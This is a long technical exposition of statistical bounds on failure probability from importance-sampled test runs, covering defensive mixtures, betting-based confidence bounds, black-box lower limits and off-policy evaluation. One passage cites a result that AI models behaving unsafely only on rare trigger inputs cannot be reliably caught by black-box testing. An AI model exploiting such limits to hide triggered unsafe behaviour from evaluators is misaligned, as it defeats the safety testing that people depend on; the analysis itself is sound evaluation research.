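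The failure probability, estimated from a hundred million ordinary runs, is about 0.00845. As the number of runs n grew, the gap between the new bound and this estimate shrank almost in proportion to 1/n, while the gap for the Clopper–Pearson bound, computed from ordinary runs, shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Changing α made little difference.

The second experiment used a simulated quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, whose state consists of 12 numbers. A conventional controller corrects each error in proportion to its size and rate of change. The drone had to reach a height of 0.92 metres within one second, stay at or above it, and never exceed 1.5 metres during the five-second flight. The learned shape missed some of the failures, and Dietrich and colleagues chose α = 0.15, so 85% of the runs came from P. That share is much more cautious than Hesterberg's usual 10% to 50%.

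With a million runs and δ = 10⁻⁶, the new bound was 0.0138. The Clopper–Pearson bound from ordinary runs was 0.0143. The true value, estimated from a hundred million ordinary runs, was about 0.0137.

Failures are fairly common in both systems. The car fails once in about 118 runs and the drone once in about 73, so 1,000 ordinary runs would typically produce about 8 car failures and 14 drone failures. DNV writes that the method can substantially improve efficiency when failures are very rare, but these experiments do not test that claim. In the quadrotor experiment, the last term of the bound alone is about 4×10⁻⁵, so if the true failure probability were one in a million, the bound would be at least 40 times too high. Any method that treats the system as a black box has a floor of this kind.

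### How much the mixture can gain

The quadrotor result can be checked by hand. Z is zero outside the failure set F, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

p² = (mean of Z)² ≤ Q(F) · (mean of Z²),

where Q(F) is the probability that a test run fails. Subtracting p² from the mean of Z² gives the variance, which is therefore at least p²·(1/Q(F) − 1). Even a perfect surrogate supplies only a share α of the runs, so Q(F) is at most α + (1 − α)·p.

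For the quadrotor, this means that at most 16.2% of the runs can fail, and the variance of Z is at least 9.7×10⁻⁴. With ln(2/δ) = 14.5 and B = 1.18, the best bound to expect is

0.0137 + 0.00017 + 0.00004 ≈ 0.0139.

Rounding and chance can explain the slightly lower 0.0138 in the paper. The same calculation for ordinary testing gives 0.0143, as the paper reports. Importance sampling lowers the bound by only a few per cent because most of the bound is p itself. The reduction in runs is larger, since ordinary testing would need about 7 million runs to reach 0.0139, though this comparison leaves out the runs used to train the Gaussian process.

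A real surrogate does worse than a perfect one. If the learned shape missed 5% of the drone's failure probability, those failures would have the full weight of 1.18, while failures inside a perfectly fitting shape would have weights of about 0.08. The variance would rise by about 70%.

The surrogate also has less to do than it might seem, because the quadrotor's nominal distribution P is almost uniform. P is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, cut off at 0.34 or less on either side of the centre, so its density along each coordinate is at most 6% lower at the edge than in the middle. Dietrich and colleagues nevertheless describe the quadrotor's failures as lying in the tails of P.

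The variance calculation also casts doubt on the 1/n rate. Dietrich and colleagues argue that the variance approaches zero when the proposal matches the failure region exactly, which would leave only the last term of the bound. However, a defensive mixture limits the weights by always drawing some runs from P, and most of these pass. Z is zero for runs that pass and positive for runs that fail, so its variance cannot be zero.

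For the cruise-control system with α = 0.5, 95% confidence and a perfect surrogate, the last term of the bound is the largest part of the gap up to about 570,000 runs, after which the square-root term is the largest. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 runs shrinks the gap by a factor of 8, close to the 10 that a 1/n rate implies. Going from one million to ten million shrinks it by a factor of only 4.5, and with still more runs the factor for each tenfold increase approaches 3.2, as a 1/√n rate implies. The paper's plots are therefore plausible over a limited range, but the 1/n rate does not continue indefinitely.

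An upper bound that falls quickly as runs are added can still start high. Here, ordinary testing gives a smaller upper bound than importance sampling up to about 15,000 runs, because the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound is still large.

### Four bounds from the same runs

The empirical Bernstein bound is one of several that a weight limit makes possible. The oldest of these is Hoeffding's inequality from 1963, which gives

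U = Z̄ + B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

It ignores the observed variance and uses the largest possible variance for observations between 0 and 1, which is 1/4 (*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, 2023).

An even simpler bound uses only the number of failures. Every run from Q either passes or fails, so the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper bound on Q(F). No weight exceeds B, so p is at most B·Q(F), and multiplying the Clopper–Pearson bound by B gives a certified upper bound on p.

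The fourth method comes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. To test whether p could be as large as some candidate value u, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that p is smaller. A cautious version of the bet multiplies the gambler's money after each run by

1 + (u − Z)/(2(B − u)).

The money grows when a run passes and shrinks when Z is larger than u. A failure with the full weight B halves the money.

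If p equals u, this factor averages 1 and the game is fair. By Ville's inequality (1939), the gambler's money then has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. At 95% confidence, the tester therefore rules out every u for which the money has reached 20. The smallest value ruled out is the upper bound.

The table compares these methods at 95% confidence for 100,000 runs with α = 0.5. The first column of results uses the cruise-control failure probability and a perfect surrogate. In a typical campaign, about 50,400 runs fail, each with a weight of 0.0168. The second column shows the bounds for a system that never failed in any of the runs.

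| Method | Cruise control (p = 0.00845) | No failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.0162 | 7.7×10⁻³ |
| Weight limit × Clopper–Pearson | above 1 | 6.0×10⁻⁵ |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.00869 | 1.7×10⁻⁴ |
| Betting | 0.00858 | 1.2×10⁻⁴ |
| Ordinary runs, Clopper–Pearson | 0.00894 | 3.0×10⁻⁵ |

Multiplying the Clopper–Pearson bound by the weight limit is useless for the cruise-control system because it treats every failure as if it had a weight of 2. When no run fails, there are no weights to overstate, and this method gives the lowest bound of the four. Ordinary testing gives an even lower bound, because half the runs went to the surrogate and produced no failures.

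The betting bound is lower than the empirical Bernstein bound in both columns. It does not need a separate allowance for underestimating the variance, and that allowance makes up most of the last term in Maurer and Pontil's inequality. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also found tighter bounds with betting in a range of simulations. The size of the bet affects the bound, so a good strategy adjusts it as the data come in, choosing each bet before seeing the next result.

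Staking as much as the rules allow would lower the betting bounds to 0.00853 and 6.0×10⁻⁵. But a single failure outside the learned region has the full weight B, and the gambler would lose all their money on it. They could not rule out any candidate after that, so the runs would give no useful bound. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest limiting the stake to a half or three quarters of the maximum.

All four methods need a finite B. When weights have no proven limit, testers sometimes truncate or normalize them, which creates other problems.

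### Fresh runs and changing proposals

Dietrich and colleagues finish learning S before they draw the runs for the bound. The order matters because the weights are correct only for points drawn from Q. Suppose a tester took 1,000 ordinary runs, of which ten failed, and then chose an S that covers only a tiny neighbourhood around each of those ten points. If the tester treated the same 1,000 runs as draws from the new mixture, the ten failures would get weights close to zero, so the estimate would be close to zero whatever the true failure probability.

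Fresh runs remove this problem because Q is already fixed when they begin, and they are independent draws from it. The probability of a false bound is then at most δ for every possible Q, so it is at most δ overall. A bad search makes the bound larger, but it is still valid. The tester must also fix α in advance, because trying several values on the same runs and reporting the lowest bound would break the guarantee.

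*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) analyses this two-stage procedure for general averages. It distinguishes the error due to the finite number of new runs, which shrinks as 1/√n, from the error due to a poorly learned proposal. It also shows how the share of the defensive component trades robustness against accuracy.

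With two stages, the search runs contribute nothing to the bound, and the final runs cannot improve the surrogate. The betting method avoids both restrictions. For the game to be fair, the expected value of Z on each run, given all earlier runs, must equal p. The runs do not have to be independent or come from the same distribution. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas proved that this condition on the expected value is exactly what makes the gambler's money a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

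Importance weighting satisfies the condition even when Q changes from run to run. The tester uses the earlier runs to choose Qₜ, the proposal for run t. Once chosen, Qₜ is fixed and cancels as a single proposal Q does, so the mean of Z given the earlier runs is p.

The tester can therefore update the surrogate after every run, as long as each update comes before the next draw and the weights stay below B. Keeping the share of draws from P constant is enough to keep the weights below B. Because Ville's inequality holds at every step of the game at once, the tester may also stop whenever the bound is low enough, which the Clopper–Pearson and empirical Bernstein bounds do not allow.

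*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses this principle to test how well a simplified model of a neural network matches the original when researchers make corresponding changes inside both. The proposal distribution is a defensive mixture whose surrogate can be updated as results come in. Asiaee derived two bounds that remain valid when the tester checks them repeatedly, one based on Hoeffding's inequality and one on betting.

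The Hoeffding version divides the permitted error probability among all possible stopping times, with smaller shares for later times. With 100,000 runs and a weight limit of 2, its margin is about 0.023, three times the margin of the ordinary Hoeffding bound. Betting needed far fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. For one simplified network that recognizes handwritten digits, ordinary sampling with betting certified at least 90% agreement after 64 tests, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,141.

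Changing the proposal did not reduce the number of tests needed. In one comparison, Asiaee certified that a simplified network with about 92% agreement exceeded 90%. Ordinary sampling needed a median of 1,217 tests, a fixed surrogate needed 1,708, and a surrogate that learned from earlier disagreements needed 3,800. In another, the task was to show that a much worse network had less than 70% agreement. The learning surrogate needed fewer tests than the fixed one, a median of 118 compared with 201, but ordinary sampling needed only 88. Each median comes from five repetitions. Disagreements were common enough in both tasks for ordinary sampling to find plenty of them, so these results are weak evidence about failures that occur once in a million runs.

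Work on language models suggests the same conclusion. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) chooses benchmark questions adaptively to estimate a model's average accuracy, but cites an argument that choosing them uniformly may do about as well.

Betting on weighted data also becomes slow when B is large. The tester must divide every result by B, which moves most of them towards zero, and the gambler must bet cautiously in case a result with the full weight appears. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) applied betting to importance-weighted records of past decisions and obtained bounds valid for any number of records. *ACTIS* (2026), a method for tuning data filters, rejected betting because evidence accumulated too slowly. It uses an approximation that becomes accurate only as the sample grows, so it lacks the finite-sample guarantee that a certified bound requires.

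An adaptive proposal helps more when the first surrogate misses a failure region. In the Gaussian example with half the draws from P, the first failure on the left would appear after about 8,600 runs on average. A tester with a fixed proposal would have to accept a weight of 2 for every such failure, or discard the runs and start again. With the betting method, the tester could immediately divide the surrogate's runs equally between the two regions. The weight of any later failure on the left would fall from 2 to less than 0.01, and the earlier runs would still count towards the bound.

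## A million runs without a failure: the limit for black-box systems

Suppose a neural controller completes a million importance-sampled runs without a failure, and its makers want to certify at 95% confidence that its failure probability p is below 10⁻⁹. A million ordinary runs without a failure would give an upper bound of 3×10⁻⁶, which is 3,000 times too high. As long as the makers treat the controller as a black box, no proposal can give a smaller bound from a million failure-free runs, even one that targets conditions that seem likely to cause failures.

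### Two systems with the same clean record

The proof compares a system that never fails with one that fails exactly on some set A, so that its failure probability is P(A). Each run from the proposal Q lands in A with probability Q(A), and all n runs miss A with probability (1 − Q(A))ⁿ. This is greater than δ whenever

Q(A) < 1 − δ^(1/n).

For a million runs at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 3.0×10⁻⁶.

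When every run misses A, the tester gets the same clean record from both systems. Suppose the tester's method always returns the same number U after a clean record. If U were below P(A), then with probability greater than δ the method would give a false bound for the system that fails on A, so U would not be a certified upper bound. U must therefore be at least P(A) for every A that satisfies the inequality.

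To get the highest floor, choose A where the importance weights are largest. P(A) equals Q(A) times the average weight of the runs that land in A. Over all runs from Q the average weight is 1, if Q is positive wherever P is, and the points with the largest weights cannot average less than that. P(A) is therefore at least Q(A). (If Q leaves out part of P, A can include that part without raising Q(A), which only makes P(A) larger.) For continuous distributions, Q(A) can be as close to the limit as we like, so

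U ≥ 1 − δ^(1/n).

This is exactly the Clopper–Pearson bound for n ordinary runs without a failure. A method can reach it only if essentially every weight is 1, which means Q is P.

Other proposals have higher floors. If half the runs come from P and half from a surrogate that ignores some large region, the weights there are 2 and the floor is 6×10⁻⁶. The Gaussian proposal with mean 4 and variance 1 is far worse because its largest weights are on the left. The region x < −0.53 has a probability of just under 3×10⁻⁶ under Q but 30% under P. A system that failed throughout this region would fail in 30% of normal conditions and still have a 5% chance of passing all million runs, so no valid method could report a bound below 0.30.

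A tester can achieve these floors by calculating the largest P(A) among all sets A with Q(A) no greater than 1 − δ^(1/n), then reporting that maximum if no run fails and 1 otherwise. If p is larger than the maximum, the failure set must have a probability under Q above 1 − δ^(1/n), so the probability of seeing no failures is below δ.

The general result holds only if the distributions are continuous. If a controller had only 1,000 possible starting conditions and no other randomness, the tester could run each one once and prove that p is zero.

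Statisticians often call this kind of comparison Le Cam's two-point method. Romano and Wolf used a similar argument against the bootstrap in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (2000). The bootstrap estimates the error of an average by repeatedly resampling the data, and it gives an interval of zero width when every observation is zero, as the normal approximation does.

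*A basic lower bound for property testing* (Fischer, 2024) proves a limit for algorithms that check a long list of values by reading only some of them. The proof puts the faults in the positions that the algorithm is least likely to read, which corresponds to choosing A where the weights are largest. If all conditions are equally likely, the result implies that distinguishing a system that never fails from one with p = 10⁻⁹ takes at least 330 million runs, even if the tester accepts a one-in-three chance of error. The inequality for U above extends the same idea to importance weights.

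### Choosing each run after seeing the last

A tester who changes the proposal during the campaign gains little, because a clean record contains no failures to learn from. The range of one continuous disturbance can be divided into 1.06 million slabs that are equally likely under P. With a million runs, at least one slab has an expected number of runs below 0.95, and so has more than a 5% chance of receiving none. A system that fails only in that slab has p = 9.4×10⁻⁷, and until a run lands there, the tester chooses runs just as they would for a system that never fails. After a clean record, U must therefore be at least 9.4×10⁻⁷, almost a thousand times the target.

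Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, obtained a related result for AI models that behave unsafely only on rare trigger inputs. In the proof, the triggers are scattered so that every query has the same probability ε of hitting one, however the tester chooses it. If a trigger turns a certainly safe output into a certainly harmful one, the worst-case expected error after m queries is at least

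(ε/4)(1 − mε).

For a million queries, this lower bound is largest at ε = 5×10⁻⁷, where the average error of an estimate is at least 6×10⁻⁸, or 60 times the controller's target. The result does not apply to certified bounds.

Scattered failures also raise the floor for U back to 3×10⁻⁶. Suppose we divide the conditions into a vast number of tiny cells and make each one a failure with probability ε, independently of the others. Whatever the tester has learned from earlier passes, a run in a new cell still fails with probability ε, so the chance of n clean runs is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Real controllers may not fail this way, but the slab example shows that ruling out scattered failures would lower the floor by a factor of only about three.

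### When some runs fail

Once failures appear, the tester can estimate their probability, but there may be other failures that no run has reached. Let F be the system's true failure set, and suppose a second system fails on F and also on a set A outside F. The two systems produce the same record unless a run lands in A.

Suppose Q(A) is about 0.6/n, so that at least one run lands in A in about 45% of campaigns. A method with 95% confidence can report less than p + P(A) for the system with the extra failures at most 5% of the time. For the original system, it can therefore do so at most 50% of the time. In at least half of all campaigns,

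U ≥ p + P(A).

If failures are at least as common under Q as in normal use, we can make P(A) at least about 0.6/n by choosing the largest weights outside F. The constant is now 0.6 instead of 3, but the floor still shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. The calculation does not assume that U is fixed, so with F empty it also covers methods whose bound after n runs without a failure depends on which points were sampled.

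Importance sampling can still greatly reduce the error in estimating failures it has found. The table compares this error with the floor for a million runs at 95% confidence. Half the importance-sampled runs come from P and half from a surrogate that matches the failures perfectly, so every weight outside F is 2.

| True p | Margin with ordinary runs | Importance-sampling error for known failures | Minimum allowance for unseen failures |
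|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.6×10⁻⁴ | 1.6×10⁻⁵ | 1.2×10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 5.2×10⁻⁵ | 1.6×10⁻⁶ | 1.2×10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.6×10⁻⁵ | 1.6×10⁻⁷ | 1.2×10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0×10⁻⁶ | 1.6×10⁻¹² | 1.2×10⁻⁶ |

The errors are 1.645 standard errors, except in the last row, which uses the zero-failure bound for ordinary runs. At p = 10⁻², importance sampling reduces the error by a factor of ten, and the allowance for unseen failures hardly matters. At p = 10⁻⁴, the error falls by a factor of 100, but the allowance keeps the certified margin from falling by more than a factor of about 13. At p = 10⁻⁹, the tester can measure the known failures to within 0.2%, but the upper bound must still be more than 1,000 times too high in at least half of campaigns. Importance sampling can therefore improve the bound substantially only when p is well above ln(1/δ)/n, which is 3×10⁻⁶ here.

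This is compatible with the large savings researchers report for estimation. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) describes problems in which p shrinks exponentially as a measure of rarity increases. Ordinary testing then needs exponentially more runs to keep the same relative error, while a good importance-sampling method needs only polynomially more. Constructing such a method normally requires analyzing the system mathematically, which is not possible for a black box.

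Even the reduction in error depends on failures being concentrated where a surrogate can target them. Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, studied yes-or-no functions whose values could be arranged in any way over a very large set of equally likely inputs. Their theorem implies that estimating the average to within 0.01, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, takes at least about 25,000 samples, even if the tester chooses each sample after seeing the previous results. Ordinary sampling needs at most 73,000, so for the worst arrangements no method can reduce the number of samples by more than a factor of about three.

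### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

A much older result applies when outcomes have no known range. In *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved that no method can give a useful confidence interval for the mean of every distribution in a class that meets three conditions: every distribution has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of at least one of them, and every mixture of two distributions in the class is also in it. Romano and Wolf explain that if the interval is certain to be finite for even one distribution in the class, its guaranteed confidence level is zero.

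The proof mixes a distribution with a very small share of another. If that share is far below 1/n, the n observations will probably all come from the original distribution. But the other distribution's mean can be as far away as we like, so even a tiny share can move the overall mean to any value. The theorem also holds when testers decide when to stop as the data come in (Chen, 2023, *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*).

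*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem for outcomes that are unlimited in both directions, whereas weighted failures are never negative. Budde and colleagues give a simpler example that covers non-negative outcomes. An outcome of size v/τ that occurs with probability τ adds v to the mean. If τ is small enough, the outcome will almost certainly be missing from the data, however large v is. This is why classical upper bounds, including Hoeffding's and the empirical Bernstein bound, need a known upper limit or a similar assumption, as *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) notes.

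The importance-sampling tester is in a better position than Bahadur and Savage's statistician, because p cannot exceed 1 and both P and Q are known. A region the tester misses can add no more to p than its probability under P. Bahadur and Savage's theorem rules out any finite bound, however many observations there are, but the tester's floor for a record without failures is finite and, under ordinary testing, falls in proportion to 1/n.

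A lower bound on the mean of a nonnegative variable is possible even without a known range. *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, 2026) proves a 2005 conjecture by Gaffke about a test of whether such a mean is above a given value. The test keeps its error probability below the stated level for every sample size, with no upper limit on the observations. A large outcome missing from the data can only raise the mean, so it cannot falsify the claim that the mean is above that value. A tester with unlimited weights can therefore certify that a controller fails too often, but cannot certify that it fails rarely enough from the weighted failures alone.

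### Proving a small weight limit

The two-system argument lets A contain any conditions, including those with the largest weights. If a tester can prove that the system is safe under those conditions, A can no longer include them, which lowers the floor.

Suppose the tester proves that every x that could cause a failure has a weight of at most B. As in the cruise-control example, the tester can multiply the Clopper–Pearson bound by B. After a clean record, this gives the certified upper bound

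U = B(1 − δ^(1/n)), or about B·ln(1/δ)/n.

A defensive mixture also limits the weights, but its limit is never below 1. Certifying p below 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence from a million runs without a failure requires the limit on the weights, B, to be at most 10⁻⁹/(3.0×10⁻⁶), or about 1/3,000. At 99.9% confidence, B must be at most about 1/6,900.

The weights cannot all be this small, because their average under Q is 1. Let G be the set of conditions that the tester has not proved safe. Every weight in G is at most B, so P(G) ≤ B·Q(G) ≤ B. A limit of 1/3,000 therefore requires a proof that the controller is safe in at least 2,999 of every 3,000 conditions it meets in normal use. Such a proof might come from comparing two Markov chains or analysing a program's code.

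In the simplest case, the tester draws every run from P restricted to G, and each weight equals P(G). Suppose a single disturbance follows the standard normal distribution, and the tester proves that the controller is safe whenever the disturbance is within 3.6 standard deviations of zero. The remaining values have a total probability of 3.2×10⁻⁴. A million runs drawn from them without a failure give an upper bound of 9.5×10⁻¹⁰, just below the target of 10⁻⁹. To reach the target by proof alone, the tester would have to prove the controller safe out to about 6.1 standard deviations.

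A stronger proof reduces the number of runs needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes 3 million clean runs if one in a thousand inputs remains unproved, and 3,000 if one in a million does. If the unproved inputs have a total probability below 10⁻⁹, no runs are needed.

If no run fails, no proposal inside G can give a smaller upper bound than sampling from P restricted to G. Repeating the two-system argument with A restricted to G shows that the bound must be at least P(G)·(1 − δ^(1/n)), which sampling from P restricted to G already achieves. Other proposals can still be useful when that distribution is hard to sample from, or when failures do occur and the tester wants to measure their probability precisely.

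In the example with 3.6 standard deviations, a single failure in a million runs would raise the bound to 1.5×10⁻⁹, which misses the target.

The proof must also be correct. If the controller actually failed in a narrow band near two standard deviations, with a total probability of 10⁻⁷, none of the million runs could land there. The reported bound would be about 100 times too low, and a separate test of a million ordinary runs would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the mistake.

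## Evaluating a policy from logged decisions: truncated and self-normalized weights

Sometimes the proposal distribution is already fixed and its weights have no useful limit. This often happens in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of decisions made under an old rule to estimate how well a new rule would perform. For example, a website's operators might estimate whether a new rule for choosing advertisements would earn more clicks before trying it on visitors. Researchers in this field have studied finite-sample bounds closely. Most of these are lower bounds on the new rule's performance, whereas a safety test needs an upper bound on a system's failure rate.

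A decision rule, or policy, gives the probability of each action in each situation. The old policy, which produced the log, takes the place of the proposal Q, and the new policy that of the nominal distribution P. The weight of a logged sequence of decisions is the product, over all steps, of the new policy's probability for the action taken divided by the old policy's. Because the log already exists, it is too late to replace Q with a defensive mixture.

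Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, computed a lower bound on a new policy's value, which is its average total reward on a scale from 0 to 1. They wanted to give companies evidence that a new policy was good enough before they risked using it. One test used a simplified version of mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. They logged 100,000 runs of up to 20 steps. The new policy could be almost three times as likely as the old one to choose a given action, so a 20-step run could have a weight of more than a billion. The largest weighted reward in the log was only about 316, and the average was 0.191.

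| Method | 95% lower bound on the value |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Truncation (Thomas and colleagues) | 0.154 |

Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound are useless here because their margins grow with the largest possible weighted reward. Anderson's inequality (1969) uses the largest observed value instead, but it is often loose and requires all the records to come from a single old policy.

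### Truncating the weights

Thomas and colleagues replaced every weighted reward X with Y = min(X, c), where c is a fixed threshold. Y never exceeds X, so its mean is at most the true value, and any lower bound on that mean is also a lower bound on the true value. Y lies between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein inequality applies with c in place of the weight limit B. Subtracting the inequality's margin from the sample mean of Y gives a lower bound that does not depend on the largest possible weight.

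A high threshold c makes the margin large, but a low one discards too much of the reward. The best threshold for mountain car was around 100. The threshold must not be chosen from the same records used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues chose it with a twentieth of the log and computed the bound from the rest.

They also proved that the bound holds even when the old policy never takes some action the new one would take. The log then contains no evidence about the rewards that follow that action, but rewards on this scale are never negative, so omitting some can only lower the expected estimate.

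Thomas and colleagues' second test used a simulator built from the records of a large company's website. In each visit, the policy chose between two kinds of advertisement up to 20 times. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visit and the new one about 0.086. From two million logged visits, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to show that it was better. With three million more visits, the bound rose to 0.0803. They then ran the new policy in the simulator and computed a third bound. Each bound has 95% confidence on its own, but the chance that at least one of the three is false could be as high as 15%.

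*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this kind of lower bound as "a safety certificate, not a symmetric standard error". Truncation is safe only for nonnegative rewards, so if rewards can be negative, the analyst must first shift them upwards using a known minimum.

### Why truncation is unsafe for an upper bound on failure

The weighted failure Z is also never negative, so truncating it can only lower its mean. An upper bound on the truncated mean can therefore be smaller than the failure probability p.

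The Gaussian example, where the proposal reaches only the right-hand one of two failure regions, shows how large the error can be. If the tester sets c to 3.4×10⁻⁴, the largest weight in the right-hand region, truncation leaves the weights on the right unchanged but reduces every weight on the left from billions to 3.4×10⁻⁴. From 100,000 runs, the empirical Bernstein formula would then give an upper bound of about 3.2×10⁻⁵, well below the true p of 2.64×10⁻⁴. The inequality is correct for the truncated mean, but that mean leaves out 88% of p.

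The tester can allow for the missing part, because P and Q are known. Truncation at c affects only conditions with a weight above c, so it lowers the mean of Z by at most the probability of those conditions under P:

p ≤ (mean of the truncated Z) + P(w > c).

*New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) takes a similar approach for averages in general. It bounds the truncation bias using a moment of the weights and chooses the threshold that minimizes the total error bound. An upper bound on failure requires such a bound on the bias.

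A small allowance requires many runs when Q is far from P. In the Gaussian example, reducing P(w > c) to 10⁻⁵ requires a threshold of about 8×10¹⁰. At that threshold, the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound falls to 10⁻⁵ only after more than 6×10¹⁶ runs.

### Bounding success from below

A simpler repair is to apply the lower bound to success. Let S equal the weight if a run passes and zero if it fails. The mean of S is 1 − p, so if L is a lower bound on that mean, then

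U = 1 − L

is an upper bound on p. Truncation is now safe, since lowering S can only raise U. Conditions that Q never samples also lower the mean of S, so they raise U too. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, call this the "mirroring trick" and credit it to earlier work by Thomas and colleagues.

To see why it works, compare the averages over all n runs. Every run either passes or fails, so S = w − Z, and therefore

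1 − S̄ = Z̄ + (1 − w̄).

If the average weight w̄ is below 1, the mirrored estimate counts the whole shortfall as possible failure. In the Gaussian example, w̄ is typically about 0.7 after 100,000 runs, so the estimate of p is about 0.3. With a threshold of 500, which is close to the best choice, the 95% upper bound is about 0.70, which is valid but too high to be useful.

The margin depends on the variance of S, which includes the weights of all passing runs. In the Gaussian example, the mean of w² is e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million. If the system fails only when x is at least 4, almost all of this comes from passing runs. Even with the optimistic normal approximation, a margin of 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence would take about 2.4×10¹⁷ runs, compared with about a million for ordinary testing.

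A safer system would not reduce this disadvantage. As failures become rarer, the variance of Z falls towards zero, but the variance of S approaches the variance of the weights. That variance is small only when nearly every weight is close to 1, in which case Q is nearly the same as P and importance sampling provides little benefit.

Mirroring widens the margin even when the weights have a small upper limit. In the cruise-control example, half the runs came from P and half from a surrogate that matched the failures. S is then close to 2 for about half the runs and zero for the rest, so 100,000 runs give a margin of about 0.005. Bounding Z directly with the empirical Bernstein inequality gave a margin of 0.00024.

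### Betting when the weights have no limit

Betting methods have the same problem with direction. To show that the mean of S is larger than some candidate value u, a gambler can multiply their money after each run by

1 − b + b·S/u,

where the stake b lies between 0 and 1. The money can never become negative, because S is never negative. To show that the mean of Z is smaller than u, the factor would have to be 1 + b·(1 − Z/u). If Z has no limit, one huge value would leave the gambler in debt, and Ville's inequality does not apply to a game in which that can happen. The only permitted stake is zero.

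Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, developed a betting bound for results with no upper limit. Instead of choosing one stake, the gambler divides the initial money among all possible stakes and leaves each share to grow or shrink on its own. The total does nearly as well as the best fixed stake would have done, so the analyst has no threshold or other setting to tune. Ryu and colleagues proved that the lower bound is usually within

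√(48·σ²·F/n)

of the true mean μ, or within 12·μ·F/n if that is larger. Here σ² is the true variance, and F = ln(√(π(n + 1))/δ²) grows very slowly with n. The lower bound itself is valid even if the variance is infinite.

In tests on artificial logs of 10,000 decisions with occasional huge weights, a common approximation based on the sample variance jumped whenever one of these weights appeared, while the betting bound stayed stable.

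Ryu and colleagues call a direct upper bound for such results "nontrivial" and do not attempt one. They instead bound a policy's value from above by mirroring, so the margin depends on the variance of w(1 − reward), which for a failure probability is the variance of S. In the Gaussian example, their formula requires about 10²⁰ runs to guarantee a margin of 10⁻⁵.

### Using the second moment of the weights

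An upper bound on p doesn't need mirroring if the tester knows the mean of w² in advance. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, derived a bound from this mean, which they write as d₂. It equals the exponential of the order-2 Rényi divergence, which measures how far P is from Q. If P and Q are the same, d₂ is 1.

Their proof uses Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. For any random quantity with variance s², the chance that it exceeds its mean by at least t is no more than s²/(s² + t²). When f lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the importance-sampling estimate is at most d₂/n. Setting the probability equal to δ and solving for t gives

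true mean ≥ estimate − √((1 − δ)·d₂/(δ·n)).

Metelli and colleagues used this lower bound to train policies. Maximizing the estimate alone would favour policies that put heavy weight on a few records that happened to have good outcomes. Subtracting the margin penalizes policies that differ too much from the one that produced the log.

Cantelli's inequality also holds in the other direction, so adding the margin to Z̄ gives a certified upper bound on p. A missed failure region cannot make the margin too small, because the tester calculates d₂ from P and Q instead of estimating it from the runs. In the Gaussian example, the margin from 100,000 runs is 41, so the bound gives no information. A margin of 10⁻⁵ requires about 1.7×10¹⁸ runs at 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9% multiplies that by 53, because the number of runs grows almost in proportion to 1/δ. With Hoeffding's inequality,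 the number grows only with ln(1/δ).

The method also requires d₂ to be finite. For normal distributions with variances σ_P² and σ_Q², this means

σ_P² < 2σ_Q².

The main text of the paper gives the condition as σ_P < 2σ_Q, but the formula in its appendix gives σ_P² < 2σ_Q². If σ_P is 1.5 times σ_Q, the condition in the main text holds but the variance of the weights is infinite.

The same appendix contains a useful result for testers who can choose Q. If Q has a larger variance than P, the weights have a limit:

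B = (σ_Q/σ_P) · exp( (μ_P − μ_Q)² / (2(σ_Q² − σ_P²)) ),

where μ_P and μ_Q are the means. In the Gaussian example, increasing the standard deviation of Q from 1 to 2 gives a weight limit of about 29 and reduces d₂ from 8.9 million to 15. Out of 100,000 runs, about nine would now fail on the left, with an average weight of 2.6. A wider proposal would therefore have revealed the region that the original one missed. Over many time steps, however, these limits multiply, just as they do in mountain car.

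An analyst with a fixed log cannot widen Q. If the old policy varied its actions less than the new one does, the weights may have no limit at all. Several recent methods address this case, but they guarantee different things:

- *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates the whole distribution of rewards and bounds the largest error at any reward level. If a failure has reward 0 and a success has reward 1, this covers the failure probability in both directions. It does not require the old policy's probabilities to stay above a fixed minimum, because it calculates the margin from the logged data. One margin has to cover every reward level, and its main term shrinks only as 1/√n, so it is too wide for very rare failures.
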